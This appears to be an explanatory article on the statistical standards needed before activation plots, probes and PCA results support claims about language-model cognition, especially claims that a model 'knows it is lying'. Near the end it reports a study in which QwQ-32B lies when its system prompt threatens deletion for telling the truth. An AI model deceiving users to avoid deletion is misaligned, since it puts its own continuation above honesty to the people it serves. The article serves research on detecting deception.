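# Standards of evidence for claims about model cognition drawn from aggregate interpretability statistics

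## How a plot of activations becomes a claim about what a model thinks

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, often a large language model, between its input and its output. In a common kind of study, they run a model under two conditions and compare recordings of its internal state. If the recordings differ on average, or form two clusters on a plot, the researchers may conclude that the model knows, intends or conceals something. Getting from a statistic about many runs to a conclusion about a mind requires several separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

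### What researchers record and how they analyse it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the list as a shared channel that each part of the network reads from and adds to. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

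Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. The researcher tells a chatbot to answer a random half of them honestly and to lie on the other half, and the chatbot complies. Just before each answer, the researcher records the activation at layer 20, which is a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers. This gives 500 activations from honest answers and 500 from lies.

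A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. The simplest way to get one is to average the lie activations, average the honest activations and subtract. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, obtained its "persona vectors" by such a subtraction: activations while a model shows a trait such as insincere flattery, minus activations while it does not. Any activation h then has a score on the direction v, its projection:

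score = (v · h) / |v|, where v = lie average − honest average

In an example with two numbers per activation instead of 4,000, the honest average is (2, 1) and the lie average is (5, 5). Subtracting the first from the second gives (3, 4), which has length 5. A new activation (4, 3) scores (3×4 + 4×3)/5 = 4.8. The honest average scores 2 and the lie average scores 7, so the new activation is slightly closer to the lie average. A violin plot shows all 1,000 scores as two shapes that are wide where many scores fall.

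Other methods look for structure without averaging the two groups first. Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the next at right angles to it, and groups may appear when the activations are plotted along these two directions. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the labels to predict "honest" or "lie" from an activation, then test on new questions. They often report its success as an AUROC, the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers turned to such tools partly because single neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, often respond to several unrelated concepts.

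All of these methods describe activations and leave the model alone. To find out what an activation does, researchers have to change it:

- Ablation removes or neutralises a component. The researcher deletes the lie direction from the activations and checks whether the chatbot still lies.
- Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of copying from a prompt about the capital of Italy into one about the capital of France, to see which copies move the answer from Paris to Rome.
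- Steering adds a direction to the activations, to see whether an honest chatbot starts to lie.

### Why researchers work with averages

A model with 40 layers that reads a 50-token prompt produces 2,000 activations. Each contains 4,000 numbers, which makes eight million numbers for one question and eight billion for the invented experiment, far too many for anyone to read. Even the features and circuits that researchers extract from activations are too numerous to inspect by hand at current model sizes, according to Barez and colleagues.

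Averages also reveal patterns too faint to see in a single case. Suppose the instruction to lie raises the score by 2 points, while other differences between prompts give the scores a standard deviation of 10. A 2-point shift is too small to detect in a single activation's score, but the average of 500 scores has a standard error of only 10/√500, or about 0.45 points, so the shift is clear.

Averaging activations over many responses can reveal patterns that no single response could. Anthropic prompted three publicly available models to adopt 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded activations over many responses. The mean difference between the ordinary assistant and the other characters aligned with the main axis of variation that PCA found among the characters. But an average describes the set and may not describe any member of it very well.

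### Five claims from one figure

Now let the researcher publish a violin plot, honest scores low and lie scores high, under the title "The model knows when it is lying". A reader could take any of five claims from it:

1. Difference: the honest and lie activations differ by more than chance would produce.
2. Decodability: someone who sees a new activation can tell which instruction the chatbot had.
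3. Use: the model uses what the probe reads, so that changing it would change the answer.
4. Mechanism: a specified process uses it in a specified way. For example, the model works out the true answer, and a later layer reverses it whenever the lie direction is active.
5. Mental state: the model knows the truth and intends to deceive.

The claims form a ladder, in the sense that each can be true while the next is false.

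*Difference without decodability.* In the earlier example, the scores shifted by 2 points against a scatter of 10. With 500 scores on each side, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 repetitions, so the difference is real. The large sample makes the shift detectable but not larger, and the two violins still overlap almost completely. If the scores follow a bell curve, a reader who called every activation above the midpoint a lie would be right about 54% of the time, and the AUROC would be about 0.56. Unless some other direction does better, a single activation is not a useful guide to its label.

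A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. Every lie prompt in the example contains the word "lie". If a trace of that word survives to layer 20, a probe can score perfectly by detecting it, even if the trace plays no part in the model's choice between yes and no. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can successfully train probes on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses.

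*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) gives an example of this gap from behavioural economics. People take different risks after settling a gain or loss than they do while it is still open on paper. Walsh and Barkett averaged the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, over 756 matched pairs of prompts and subtracted the "open" average from the "settled" one. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompt, including new ones written by a different model. They then pushed the activations both ways along this direction while Gemma chose how much to bet. If the direction controlled risk-taking, opposite pushes should have moved the bets in opposite ways. The median bet did not move at any strength, and the mean rose a little whichever way they pushed.

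The result does not quite prove that Gemma ignores the distinction, because Walsh and Barkett's direction may have been a weak way to manipulate the concept. In a rougher side test, they steered the model while it classified each outcome as settled or open, and the share of "settled" verdicts rose only from 14% to 20%. The clean separation on held-out prompts did not indicate that the direction might be weak either.

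In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told a Gemma model to answer factual statements deceptively, then used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe's direction into features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features that appeared on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. An accurate probe can therefore combine features that the model relies on with features that it mostly does not, and the probe's accuracy can't be used to tell them apart.

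*Use without the proposed mechanism.* Suppose ablation does change the chatbot's answers. If the mechanism in the list is right, removing the reversal should turn false answers into true ones, whether the truth is yes or no. If the answers all drift towards "no" instead, the model was using the direction, but not in the way proposed. Tiwari and colleagues found a very similar result. Across 800 statements, ablating the shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The features pushed the model towards the word "True", and removing them did not make it more accurate or restore honesty.

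Barez and colleagues likewise argue, in general terms, that showing that an intervention changes behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. They add that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several places where the network represents refusal.

Confirming that one layer retrieves the true answer and a later one reverses it does not establish that a model intends to deceive. A ten-line computer program could do the same. It would look up the capital of Australia, check whether a "lie" setting is on, and print a false answer if so. Few people would say that the program intends to deceive anyone.

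The chatbot may differ from the program in ways that matter, but the reversal does not show that it does. On the standard philosophical account, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) applies to such studies, deception means intentionally causing a false belief, and lying means asserting something one does not believe. A false sentence in a joke, a story, a role-play or an honest mistake is therefore not a lie. The chatbot gave false answers to the person who had asked for them, which looks more like role-play than deceit. Researchers have nonetheless used mental language on the basis of probe results. Williams and colleagues discuss Azaria and Mitchell's "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023) and the reply by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if the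 system uses it.

Often a single verb turns a description of activations into a claim about what a model thinks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists six recurring patterns in which the wording of a claim implies stronger causal evidence than the method can provide. In one, researchers observe which SAE features are active on certain inputs and write that the model "represents" a concept.

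The order of the ladder holds for arguments that start from activations. People attribute intentions to each other from behaviour alone, without knowing what the neurons are doing, and someone could argue for a model's intentions from its behaviour too. The violin plot would add little to that argument.

### A dead salmon and other precedents

Psychology and the social sciences faced this problem earlier, in a replication crisis that showed common research practices had produced many false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists three of the reforms that followed: registering analyses in advance, designing studies with more statistical power, and correcting for the number of tests.

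Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one for a change in signal during a task. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), presented at a conference that June, reports an fMRI scan of a dead fish. The researchers showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a statistically significant change in signal during the task, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

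Craig Bennett and colleagues used a threshold that noise passes about once in 1,000 tests, so 8,064 tests would yield about eight false alarms on average. Neighbouring voxels also tend to vary together, so false alarms can clump and look like an active region. According to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, the cluster's position along the midline of the brain startled Bennett most. Once the team corrected for the number of tests, no significant voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold.

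Many researchers left out this correction even though the software they already used could make it. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant fMRI articles in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* and found that 67 reported no correction. They noted that the problem extends well beyond brain imaging, citing work in clinical epidemiology in which repeated testing had linked people's star signs to their health.

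For the salmon, even the lowest claim on the ladder, that there was a difference beyond chance, was false. Researchers have since run similar checks on language models with random weights. But correcting for multiple tests helps only with that lowest claim. Even when a brain region really does respond, it may take part in many mental processes, and neuroscientists call the error of inferring one of them from the response "reverse inference". A lie direction that also responded to fiction, sarcasm and trick questions would raise the same problem, however small its p-value.

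## What a difference between two distributions shows

In a violin plot with scores on the vertical axis, each shape is widest at the most common scores. Plotting software smooths the scores before drawing, so a violin can taper off beyond the highest score in the data, and two nearby humps can blur into one. It also tends to give 50 scores the same area as 50,000. For judging a single activation, the overlap between the violins matters more than the gap between their medians, which most readers notice first. The overlap is the part of the lie violin at heights where honest scores are also common.

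### A tiny p-value beside a weak signal

Suppose the researcher repeats the lying experiment with 4,000 questions, half answered honestly and half with lies. The scores in each group follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same standard deviation, and the lie average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. Statisticians call this standardised gap Cohen's d:

d = (lie average − honest average) / standard deviation

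A significance test divides the gap by its standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary if the researcher drew new questions. Here the standard error is √(1/2000 + 1/2000), or about 0.032 standard deviations, so t = 0.3/0.032 ≈ 9.5. If the two kinds of answer had the same average score, a gap this large would occur less than once in a billion billion repetitions.

The two violins nevertheless share about 88% of their area. For bell curves of equal width the overlap is 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The AUROC follows from d as well. Subtract a random honest score from a random lie score. The result is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2, because both scores vary. The chance that it is positive is

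AUROC = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.21) ≈ 0.58

The t statistic grows with the square root of the sample size. The overlap and the AUROC don't grow at all, because they depend only on d:

| d | t with 2,000 per group | Overlap | AUROC | Accuracy with a cut-off at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 96% | 0.53 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 88% | 0.58 | 56% |
| 1 | 32 | 62% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 2 | 63 | 32% | 0.92 | 84% |
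| 3 | 95 | 13% | 0.98 | 93% |

Every row passes the usual thresholds for significance, including the first, where the score is barely better than chance. A standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses for some of its probes, gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of about 0.57 to 0.60 in the invented case. More questions would narrow the interval around 0.58 without moving it towards 1. If the distributions are lopsided or have two humps, the formula no longer holds, and the researcher should count how many of the four million lie–honest pairs are in the right order.

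A d of 0.3 may still be a useful clue about how the model processes the instruction, but a monitor would need a far larger separation to pick out a few lies among many honest answers. The tiny p-value also doesn't show that the model learned anything about lying, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports highly significant results from a network with random weights.

### One average, several processes

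The formulas above describe where the scores ended up. They leave open how the scores got there. Suppose that the same questions go to the chatbot under both instructions, and that lying raises the average score by 0.3. At least three processes would do that:

- every question's score rises by 0.3;
- one question in ten rises by 3 and the rest stay put (0.1 × 3 = 0.3);
- 65% of the questions rise by 1 and 35% fall by 1 (0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3).

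The first case is consistent with the instruction always adding a small amount of something to the activations. In the second case, the researcher has found an effect on a tenth of the questions, perhaps the ones with numbers in them, and none on the others. The third case is the hardest to reconcile with naming the axis "deception", because the lie has the lower score on a third of the questions.

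Violin plots only partly distinguish these processes. Suppose the honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the size of each move is unrelated to the starting score. The second process then produces a lie violin with a stretched upper tail, which a careful reader might spot. The third produces a single hump about 1.4 times as wide as the honest one, because two bell curves only two standard deviations apart merge without a dip between them. The AUROC doesn't help either, at 0.58 for the first process, 0.55 for the second and 0.58 for the third.

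*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) illustrates the general version of this problem with sets of four graphs in which a treatment has the same average effect but very different individual effects. The graphs in one set show an effect that is constant, one that varies a little, one that is often negative, and one that is usually zero but occasionally large. The paper describes a doctor planning a trial of a coronavirus drug, who expected it to raise survival by 25 percentage points. Since each patient either survives or dies, the drug might save 250 out of 1,000 patients and make no difference to the rest, or it might save 350 and kill 100. Gelman and colleagues add that an average effect depends on which people are averaged over. In the same way, an average over a dataset depends on which prompts it contains.

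Their graphs had to be hypothetical because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Interpretability researchers, however, can run the same prompt twice, changing only the instruction or the activation under study, then subtract one score from the other and plot the 2,000 differences. The first process would appear as a spike at 0.3, the second as a large pile at 0 and a small one at 3, and the third as piles at +1 and −1.

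Paired differences can also make two overlapping distributions look well separated. If a question's honest and lie scores correlate at 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.45, and t for 2,000 pairs rises from 9.5 to about 30. The AUROC for telling lies from honest answers is still 0.58. If the differences follow a bell curve, a quarter of the questions still shift in the opposite direction from the average. Pairing is a good way to see effects on individual questions, but an effect size computed from paired differences can't replace one computed from the separate groups.

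### A feature for one sentence pattern, and steering that reversed

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post by a researcher who had made this mistake twice, applies the point to experiments that change the model. Researchers often ablate a component, compare a metric's average with and without the ablation, and conclude that the component matters for the task. But the average still moves in the same direction, though by less, however many prompts are added on which the component does nothing. The conclusion would then hold for only part of the task.

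The post's first case involves indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which the model completes a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is Anna. If A is the recipient and B is the giver, the names appear in the order ABBA. If the sentence opens with "Tom and Anna" instead, the order is BABA. Researchers commonly mix the two, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines the task as equal parts ABBA and BABA. The post's author and a colleague found a sparse-autoencoder feature that appeared to matter for the task when they averaged over all the prompts. When they looked at where it was active, they found that it was involved only in the BABA prompts. In an equal mix, a feature that adds 1 to the metric on BABA prompts and 0 on ABBA prompts has the same average effect, 0.5, as a feature that adds 0.5 on every prompt.

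The pattern extended beyond one feature. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit (the set of components and connections that produce an answer) for every prompt in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Grouped by similarity, the circuits fell cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster. But in the Qwen2.5 and Llama models that *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examined, ABBA and BABA prompts shared a cluster, and sentences in the passive voice mostly split off instead. So a researcher can't assume that the right subgroups for one model are right for another.

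The second case is steering. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as the steering grew stronger, but the response fell on a sizeable share of individual questions. The post refers to a larger study by its author and others, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which tested 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most about a model's opinions, personality or attitude to risk. The researchers built each steering direction by the usual subtraction, added it to the activations at seven strengths, some negative, and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that displayed the trait. They then fitted a line through the seven results for each question. A positive slope means that steering worked as intended, but in several datasets almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

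Part of the variation in steering effects between questions came from a bias towards particular answer options. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options so that "A" and "B" were each the trait answer half the time, but the model was still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter changed from dataset to dataset. The same thing happened with "Yes" and "No" in datasets that used those options. These two biases accounted for much of the variation in some datasets and very little in others. Balancing the dataset had removed the bias from the data used to build the steering direction, but not from the effects of steering on individual questions.

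In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 such datasets in Llama 2 7B, one of the models Tan and colleagues had used. They built the directions from seven styles of prompt. With every style, steering increased the preference for the intended answer on average but reduced it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset. The overall split is close to the invented 65/35 mixture, though the average alone would look like success.

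Any drop in preference counts as a reversal here, however small, even if the model's answer stays the same. A direction that only perturbed the activations at random would reverse about half the questions, so a rate near 50% may mean that the direction is useless rather than that two groups of questions respond in opposite ways. The full distribution helps to distinguish these cases. Tan and colleagues found that in datasets where steering worked poorly, the slopes often formed two clusters, and that in some of these datasets one cluster was negative.

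Braun and colleagues also linked the reversals to the overlap between the distributions. They projected the activations for trait and non-trait answers onto the steering direction and measured the separation with d′, which is closely related to d. Datasets with better separation had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. A correlation across 36 datasets in one model is modest evidence, but it is a practical reason to report the overlap along with the gap.

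### Twenty thousand tokens, 960 observations

The calculations so far have treated each score as independent evidence. But researchers often collect one activation per token, and tokens from the same prompt share a topic, a style, an instruction and most of their preceding text. If one token in a prompt has a high score, its neighbours probably do too, so the hundredth token adds much less information than the first.

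Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. Let m be the number of tokens per prompt, and let ρ, the intraclass correlation, be the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts. Then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of tokens / design effect

With 200 prompts of 100 tokens and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 20,000 tokens carry about as much information as 960 independent observations. If each prompt belongs to only one condition, a researcher who ignored the clustering would report a standard error too small by a factor of √20.8, or about 4.6, and a reported t of 9.5 would be about 2.1 after correction. Recording 1,000 tokens from each prompt instead of 100 would raise the effective sample size from about 960 to nearly 1,000, while doubling the number of prompts would double it.

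The same arithmetic limits a lie detector that averages its scores over a whole response. If each token's score had a d of 0.3 and the scores were independent, averaging 100 of them would give a d of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98. With a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between scores, the average would have a d of only 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.68.

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, ran into the same problem when comparing attention heads instead of tokens. An attention head is a model component that moves information between tokens, and a retrieval head is one that copies a fact from much earlier in the text. LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and Bayram classed 42 of them as retrieval heads. Retrieval heads scored higher than the others on a measure of the size of certain weights (d = 0.47). A t-test that treated every head as independent gave p = 0.000007.

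Bayram then shuffled the "retrieval" labels among the heads within each layer, 10,000 times, and checked how often the shuffled labels produced a gap as large as the real one. The p-value rose to 0.43. Shuffling within layers preserves any difference between layers, so the original gap may have reflected only which layers the retrieval heads were in. Two other models, with a d of −0.49 and 0.50, passed the same test easily. All three gaps were almost equal in size, so effect size can't replace this check.

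The simplest way to handle clustered tokens is to average their scores within each prompt, so that each prompt contributes one score. A clustered bootstrap keeps more of the data. The researcher draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, takes all the tokens from each, and recomputes the AUROC. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the AUROCs form a confidence interval that accounts for the clustering. If the claim extends beyond one model or dataset, models and datasets are clusters too. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) resampled models, then datasets within models, then pairs of examples, when it pooled the results of one experiment.

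Dependence also affects probes. If tokens from one prompt land in both the training set and the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the prompt. Researchers avoid this by keeping all tokens from a prompt in the same set. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained probes to predict how a model would react to a disturbance in its written reasoning. Grouping the split by prompt changed their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The leak was evidently harmless in that case, but the grouped split was needed to show it.

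### Choosing the layer after seeing the scores

Before drawing a violin plot, a researcher chooses a layer, a token position, a way of finding the direction and a metric. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) discloses how it searched among such options. It shortlisted five layers of a Llama model, then compared three kinds of classifier and three ways of selecting tokens at each, which makes 45 combinations on top of the layers it had already discarded. Searching is fine, but if the researcher reports the winning combination's score on the same data used to choose it, that score tends to be too high because the combination won partly by luck.

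The amount that chance adds to the best layer's score depends on the sample size. If a probe can't distinguish lies from honest answers, its true AUROC is 0.5 at every layer. When it is tested at 40 layers on 50 lies and 50 honest answers, chance moves each layer's result by about 0.06 in either direction, and the best of 40 independent layers would average about 0.63. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation would be smaller. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the inflation shrinks to under 0.03.

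Studies that measured the inflation found it small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and compared the peak accuracy with the accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data. The average difference for each task ranged from 0.001 to 0.019. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* chose its best directions on one held-out set and reported them on another, which did not materially change the results. Both studies had strong signals and plenty of test data. A finding of 0.62 on a hundred hand-written deception prompts has neither, so the inflation could be larger there.

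Researchers can remove most of the selection bias by choosing a layer on one part of the data and testing it on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picked one of 32 layers using only training data and kept matched pairs of examples together throughout. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) split 444 programming tasks into training and test sets 50 times, chose the layer afresh within each training set, and tested each choice once on the tasks left out. It chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 rounds and layer 29 in 13. The signal was real, but the chosen layer varied too much to place the signal specifically at layer 30.

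Fixing one layer in advance avoids a search over layers but can miss the layer where a probe works best. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), probes at the best layer of two small models had AUROCs 0.009 to 0.060 higher than probes at the last layer on the study's harder data, and the best layer varied with the model and the kind of bias. A weak result at a single layer is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent from the model.

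The choice of metric can matter far more than the choice of layer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuits using two methods, both of which researchers use. The first keeps every outgoing connection of the selected components, and the second keeps only the connections that the search selected. A circuit's accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the first method.

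### Splitting the data after the fact

An average can hide subgroups, so it makes sense to look for them. In the discussion under the population-statistics post, a reader asked for a better measure of whether a feature or steering direction works. The author recommended reporting the variance across examples alongside the mean, and checking how much of that variance a suspected factor, such as the order of the names, accounts for. But the author warned that this works only if the researcher has a reason to suspect the factor beforehand. Trying different splits until one shows a difference would be p-hacking, and removing awkward examples until the variance looks small would, in practice, be p-hacking too.

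Suppose a feature has the same effect on every prompt, and a researcher tries 20 unrelated ways of dividing the prompts, such as by length, topic or first letter. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one split shows a "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The researcher can guard against this by exploring splits on half of the prompts, writing down the one that looks interesting, and testing only that one on the other half.

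Even a difference that survives may not show that a model handles two kinds of input differently. Makou and colleagues gave five small models a copying exercise and grouped the words by how often they occur in the training data. The circuits they extracted for rare and common words looked different, but each circuit worked almost as well on the other groups' words. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the performance. Repeating the extraction on a single group of words also produced circuits that looked different from each other. To check that running circuits on other groups' words could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two separate rules depending on a cue. In those networks, the circuits for one rule did not work for the other.

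## What a separation in a PCA plot shows

A PCA plot uses the labels only to colour the points, whereas the direction behind a violin plot usually comes from the labels. So if honest answers and lies form two clusters in a PCA plot, fitting the labels can't have produced them. The separation shows only that something which differs between the two groups is among the largest sources of variation in that particular set of prompts. It doesn't show that the model organises its activations by honesty, although the plot can give that impression and so look like stronger evidence than a probe score.

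### The first component follows the largest difference

Let half of the activations come from honest answers and half from lies, and let δ be the lie average minus the honest average. Within each group, the activations scatter equally in every direction with a variance of 1, so the covariance within a group is the identity matrix, I. PCA first subtracts the overall average, which lies halfway between the groups. The honest average is then at −δ/2 and the lie average at +δ/2. Each adds (δ/2)(δ/2)ᵀ = δδᵀ/4 to the scatter, because the minus signs cancel:

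total covariance = I + δδᵀ/4

variance along a direction u of length 1 = 1 + (u · δ)²/4

The variance is largest, at 1 + |δ|²/4, when u points along δ, and it is 1 in every direction perpendicular to δ. The first component therefore points along δ, whatever caused δ. If the lie prompts are also longer, ruder or more alarming than the honest ones, δ includes the effects of those differences too.

Suppose the two sets of prompts differ in format as well as in the concept under study. The format shifts the activations by 4 units, and the concept shifts them by 0.5 units in a perpendicular direction. Then δ = (4, 0.5), with length √16.25 ≈ 4.03. The first component has a cosine of 4/4.03 ≈ 0.99 with the format direction and 0.5/4.03 ≈ 0.12 with the concept direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

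The clusters would look almost perfectly separated, with an AUROC of 0.998 along the first component, though the AUROC along the concept's own direction is only 0.64. If the concept had no effect, the distance between the clusters would shrink from 4.03 to 4.00, a change too small to see in the plot. Researchers can separate the effect of the concept from that of the format by writing both honest and lying prompts in each format.

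Farquhar, Varma and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Burns, Ye and colleagues had found in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that PCA could often recover a direction correlated with the truth, and suggested that truth may be a salient feature inside models. They gave the model each question twice, once with each possible answer, and applied PCA to the differences between the two activations.

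Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, on movie reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the two answers. With ordinary prompts, PCA separated favourable from unfavourable reviews well. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and PCA separated the prompts by the random word instead. Both prompts in a pair ended in the same word, so subtracting one from the other would have cancelled any effect the word had equally on both. Evidently the word also changed how the model encoded the difference between "positive" and "negative".

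A more realistic version of the experiment inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and PCA then recovered that opinion. The information about the reviews still appeared in the three-dimensional plots, as a smaller split inside each of Alice's clusters.

### Truth clusters that vanish

The derivation assumed equal scatter in every direction, but real prompts vary in topic, length and style, and the first components may capture that variation instead of δ. Suppose honest answers and lies are 3 standard deviations apart along δ, enough for an AUROC of 0.98. The variance along δ is then 1 + 9/4 = 3.25. If topic and length each produce a variance of 4, at right angles to δ and to each other, the first two components capture topic and length. The plot then shows a single cloud with the colours completely mixed, even though a probe could separate the groups almost perfectly.

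Rare conditions are even easier to miss. If a share p of the activations comes from lies, the factor 1/4 becomes p(1 − p). With 1% lies, the same difference adds 0.09 to the variance instead of 2.25.

Curated data can make truth look more prominent than it usually is. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had Llama-3.1-8B judge statements as true or false under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. When every statement used the same template to place a city in a country, true and false statements began to form separate clusters at about layer 8 and stayed apart until the last layer under all three instructions. True and false open-domain claims from two noisier datasets overlapped at every layer.

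A two-dimensional plot cannot establish limited linear separability, although one of the paper's captions describes this overlap as a sign of it. Probes trained on the templated topics could still predict the instructed answer on the open-domain claims to some extent. Long and colleagues attribute the vanished clusters to variation in wording, which dominates the first components when sentences no longer share a template. The model's knowledge may matter too. Under the neutral instruction, it correctly judged 97% of the plain templated statements but only about 75% of the open-domain claims, so the "true" and "false" labels may have matched its internal state less well on those claims. Either way, a plot of city statements is poor evidence for a general truth direction, because the template removes most of the variation that would normally compete with truth in the first components.

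Groups can also separate because they contain different words. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, gave three models true and false answers from four benchmarks and recorded the activation at each answer's last token. For each layer, Aiersilan divided the distance between the true and false averages by the spread within the groups. In six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, this ratio peaked at layer 0, before the model had done any processing. The activation at that layer depends only on the token itself, so the difference could reflect only which tokens the true and false answers ended with.

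The clouds in the layer 0 plots overlapped heavily, so a reader who saw them would probably not have been misled, unlike someone who picked the "truth layer" by the ratio alone. For two of the models, PCA plots separated true from false answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, at the layers where probes worked best. Linear probes at about the same depth had an AUROC of about 0.91. A list of final words is not enough to explain that separation, but Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on the same benchmark, so the separation may still depend on how the benchmark's false answers were written.

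### Threats and lies in QwQ-32B

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, went from a PCA plot to a claim about "strategic deception". They studied QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each prompt stated a fact in the system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation), and then a user asked a yes-or-no question about it. The system prompt had one of three endings:

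- Threat: the model will be deleted if it leaks the truth and will remain operational if it lies.
- Neutral: no ending.
- Option: the model can always choose to lie or be honest.

With the threat, the model lied at least 60% of the time in every category of facts. Wang and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of the threat and neutral versions of 400 statements, then applied PCA. At layer 46, the plot separated threat prompts from neutral ones, and true statements from false ones. They labelled the threat points the "liar condition". For each statement, they then subtracted the neutral activation from the threat activation, and they took the first principal component of these differences as the direction for strategic deception.

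The threat prompt mentions deletion, gives the model an incentive, is longer than the neutral prompt and contains the phrase "Unknown by the user", which the neutral prompt omits. A plot coloured by prompt can't separate the effects of these differences from deception. In some categories, up to 40% of the threat prompts may not have led to a lie, yet they have the same colour as those that did. The activations also came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of the reasoning that Wang and colleagues use to define strategic deception.

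The paper then reports 89% accuracy for a detector that scores a new activation by its cosine with the direction. The test used threat prompts and option prompts, but the model never lied in response to the option prompt, so every lie in the test occurred under threat. The paper does not specify whether the correct label was the type of prompt or whether the model lied. If it was the type of prompt, the detector distinguished two pieces of text. If it was whether the model lied, a detector that responded only to the threat would catch every lie and misclassify only the honest answers given under threat. With equal numbers of the two prompts and a lying rate of 78% under threat, that detector's accuracy would be (100% + 78%)/2 = 89%.

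The detector did worst on statements about companies, the topic the model knew least about. A detector that responded only to the threat would also do worst there when scored against the model's actual answers, because the threat led to fewer lies where the model was less sure of the facts.

The option prompt also mentions lying, which rules out the explanation that the detector was just responding to the topic. But the option prompts contain no lies, so they can test only for false alarms, although Wang and colleagues describe the detector's performance on them as strong generalisation. A much better test would compare lies with honest answers given under the same threat.

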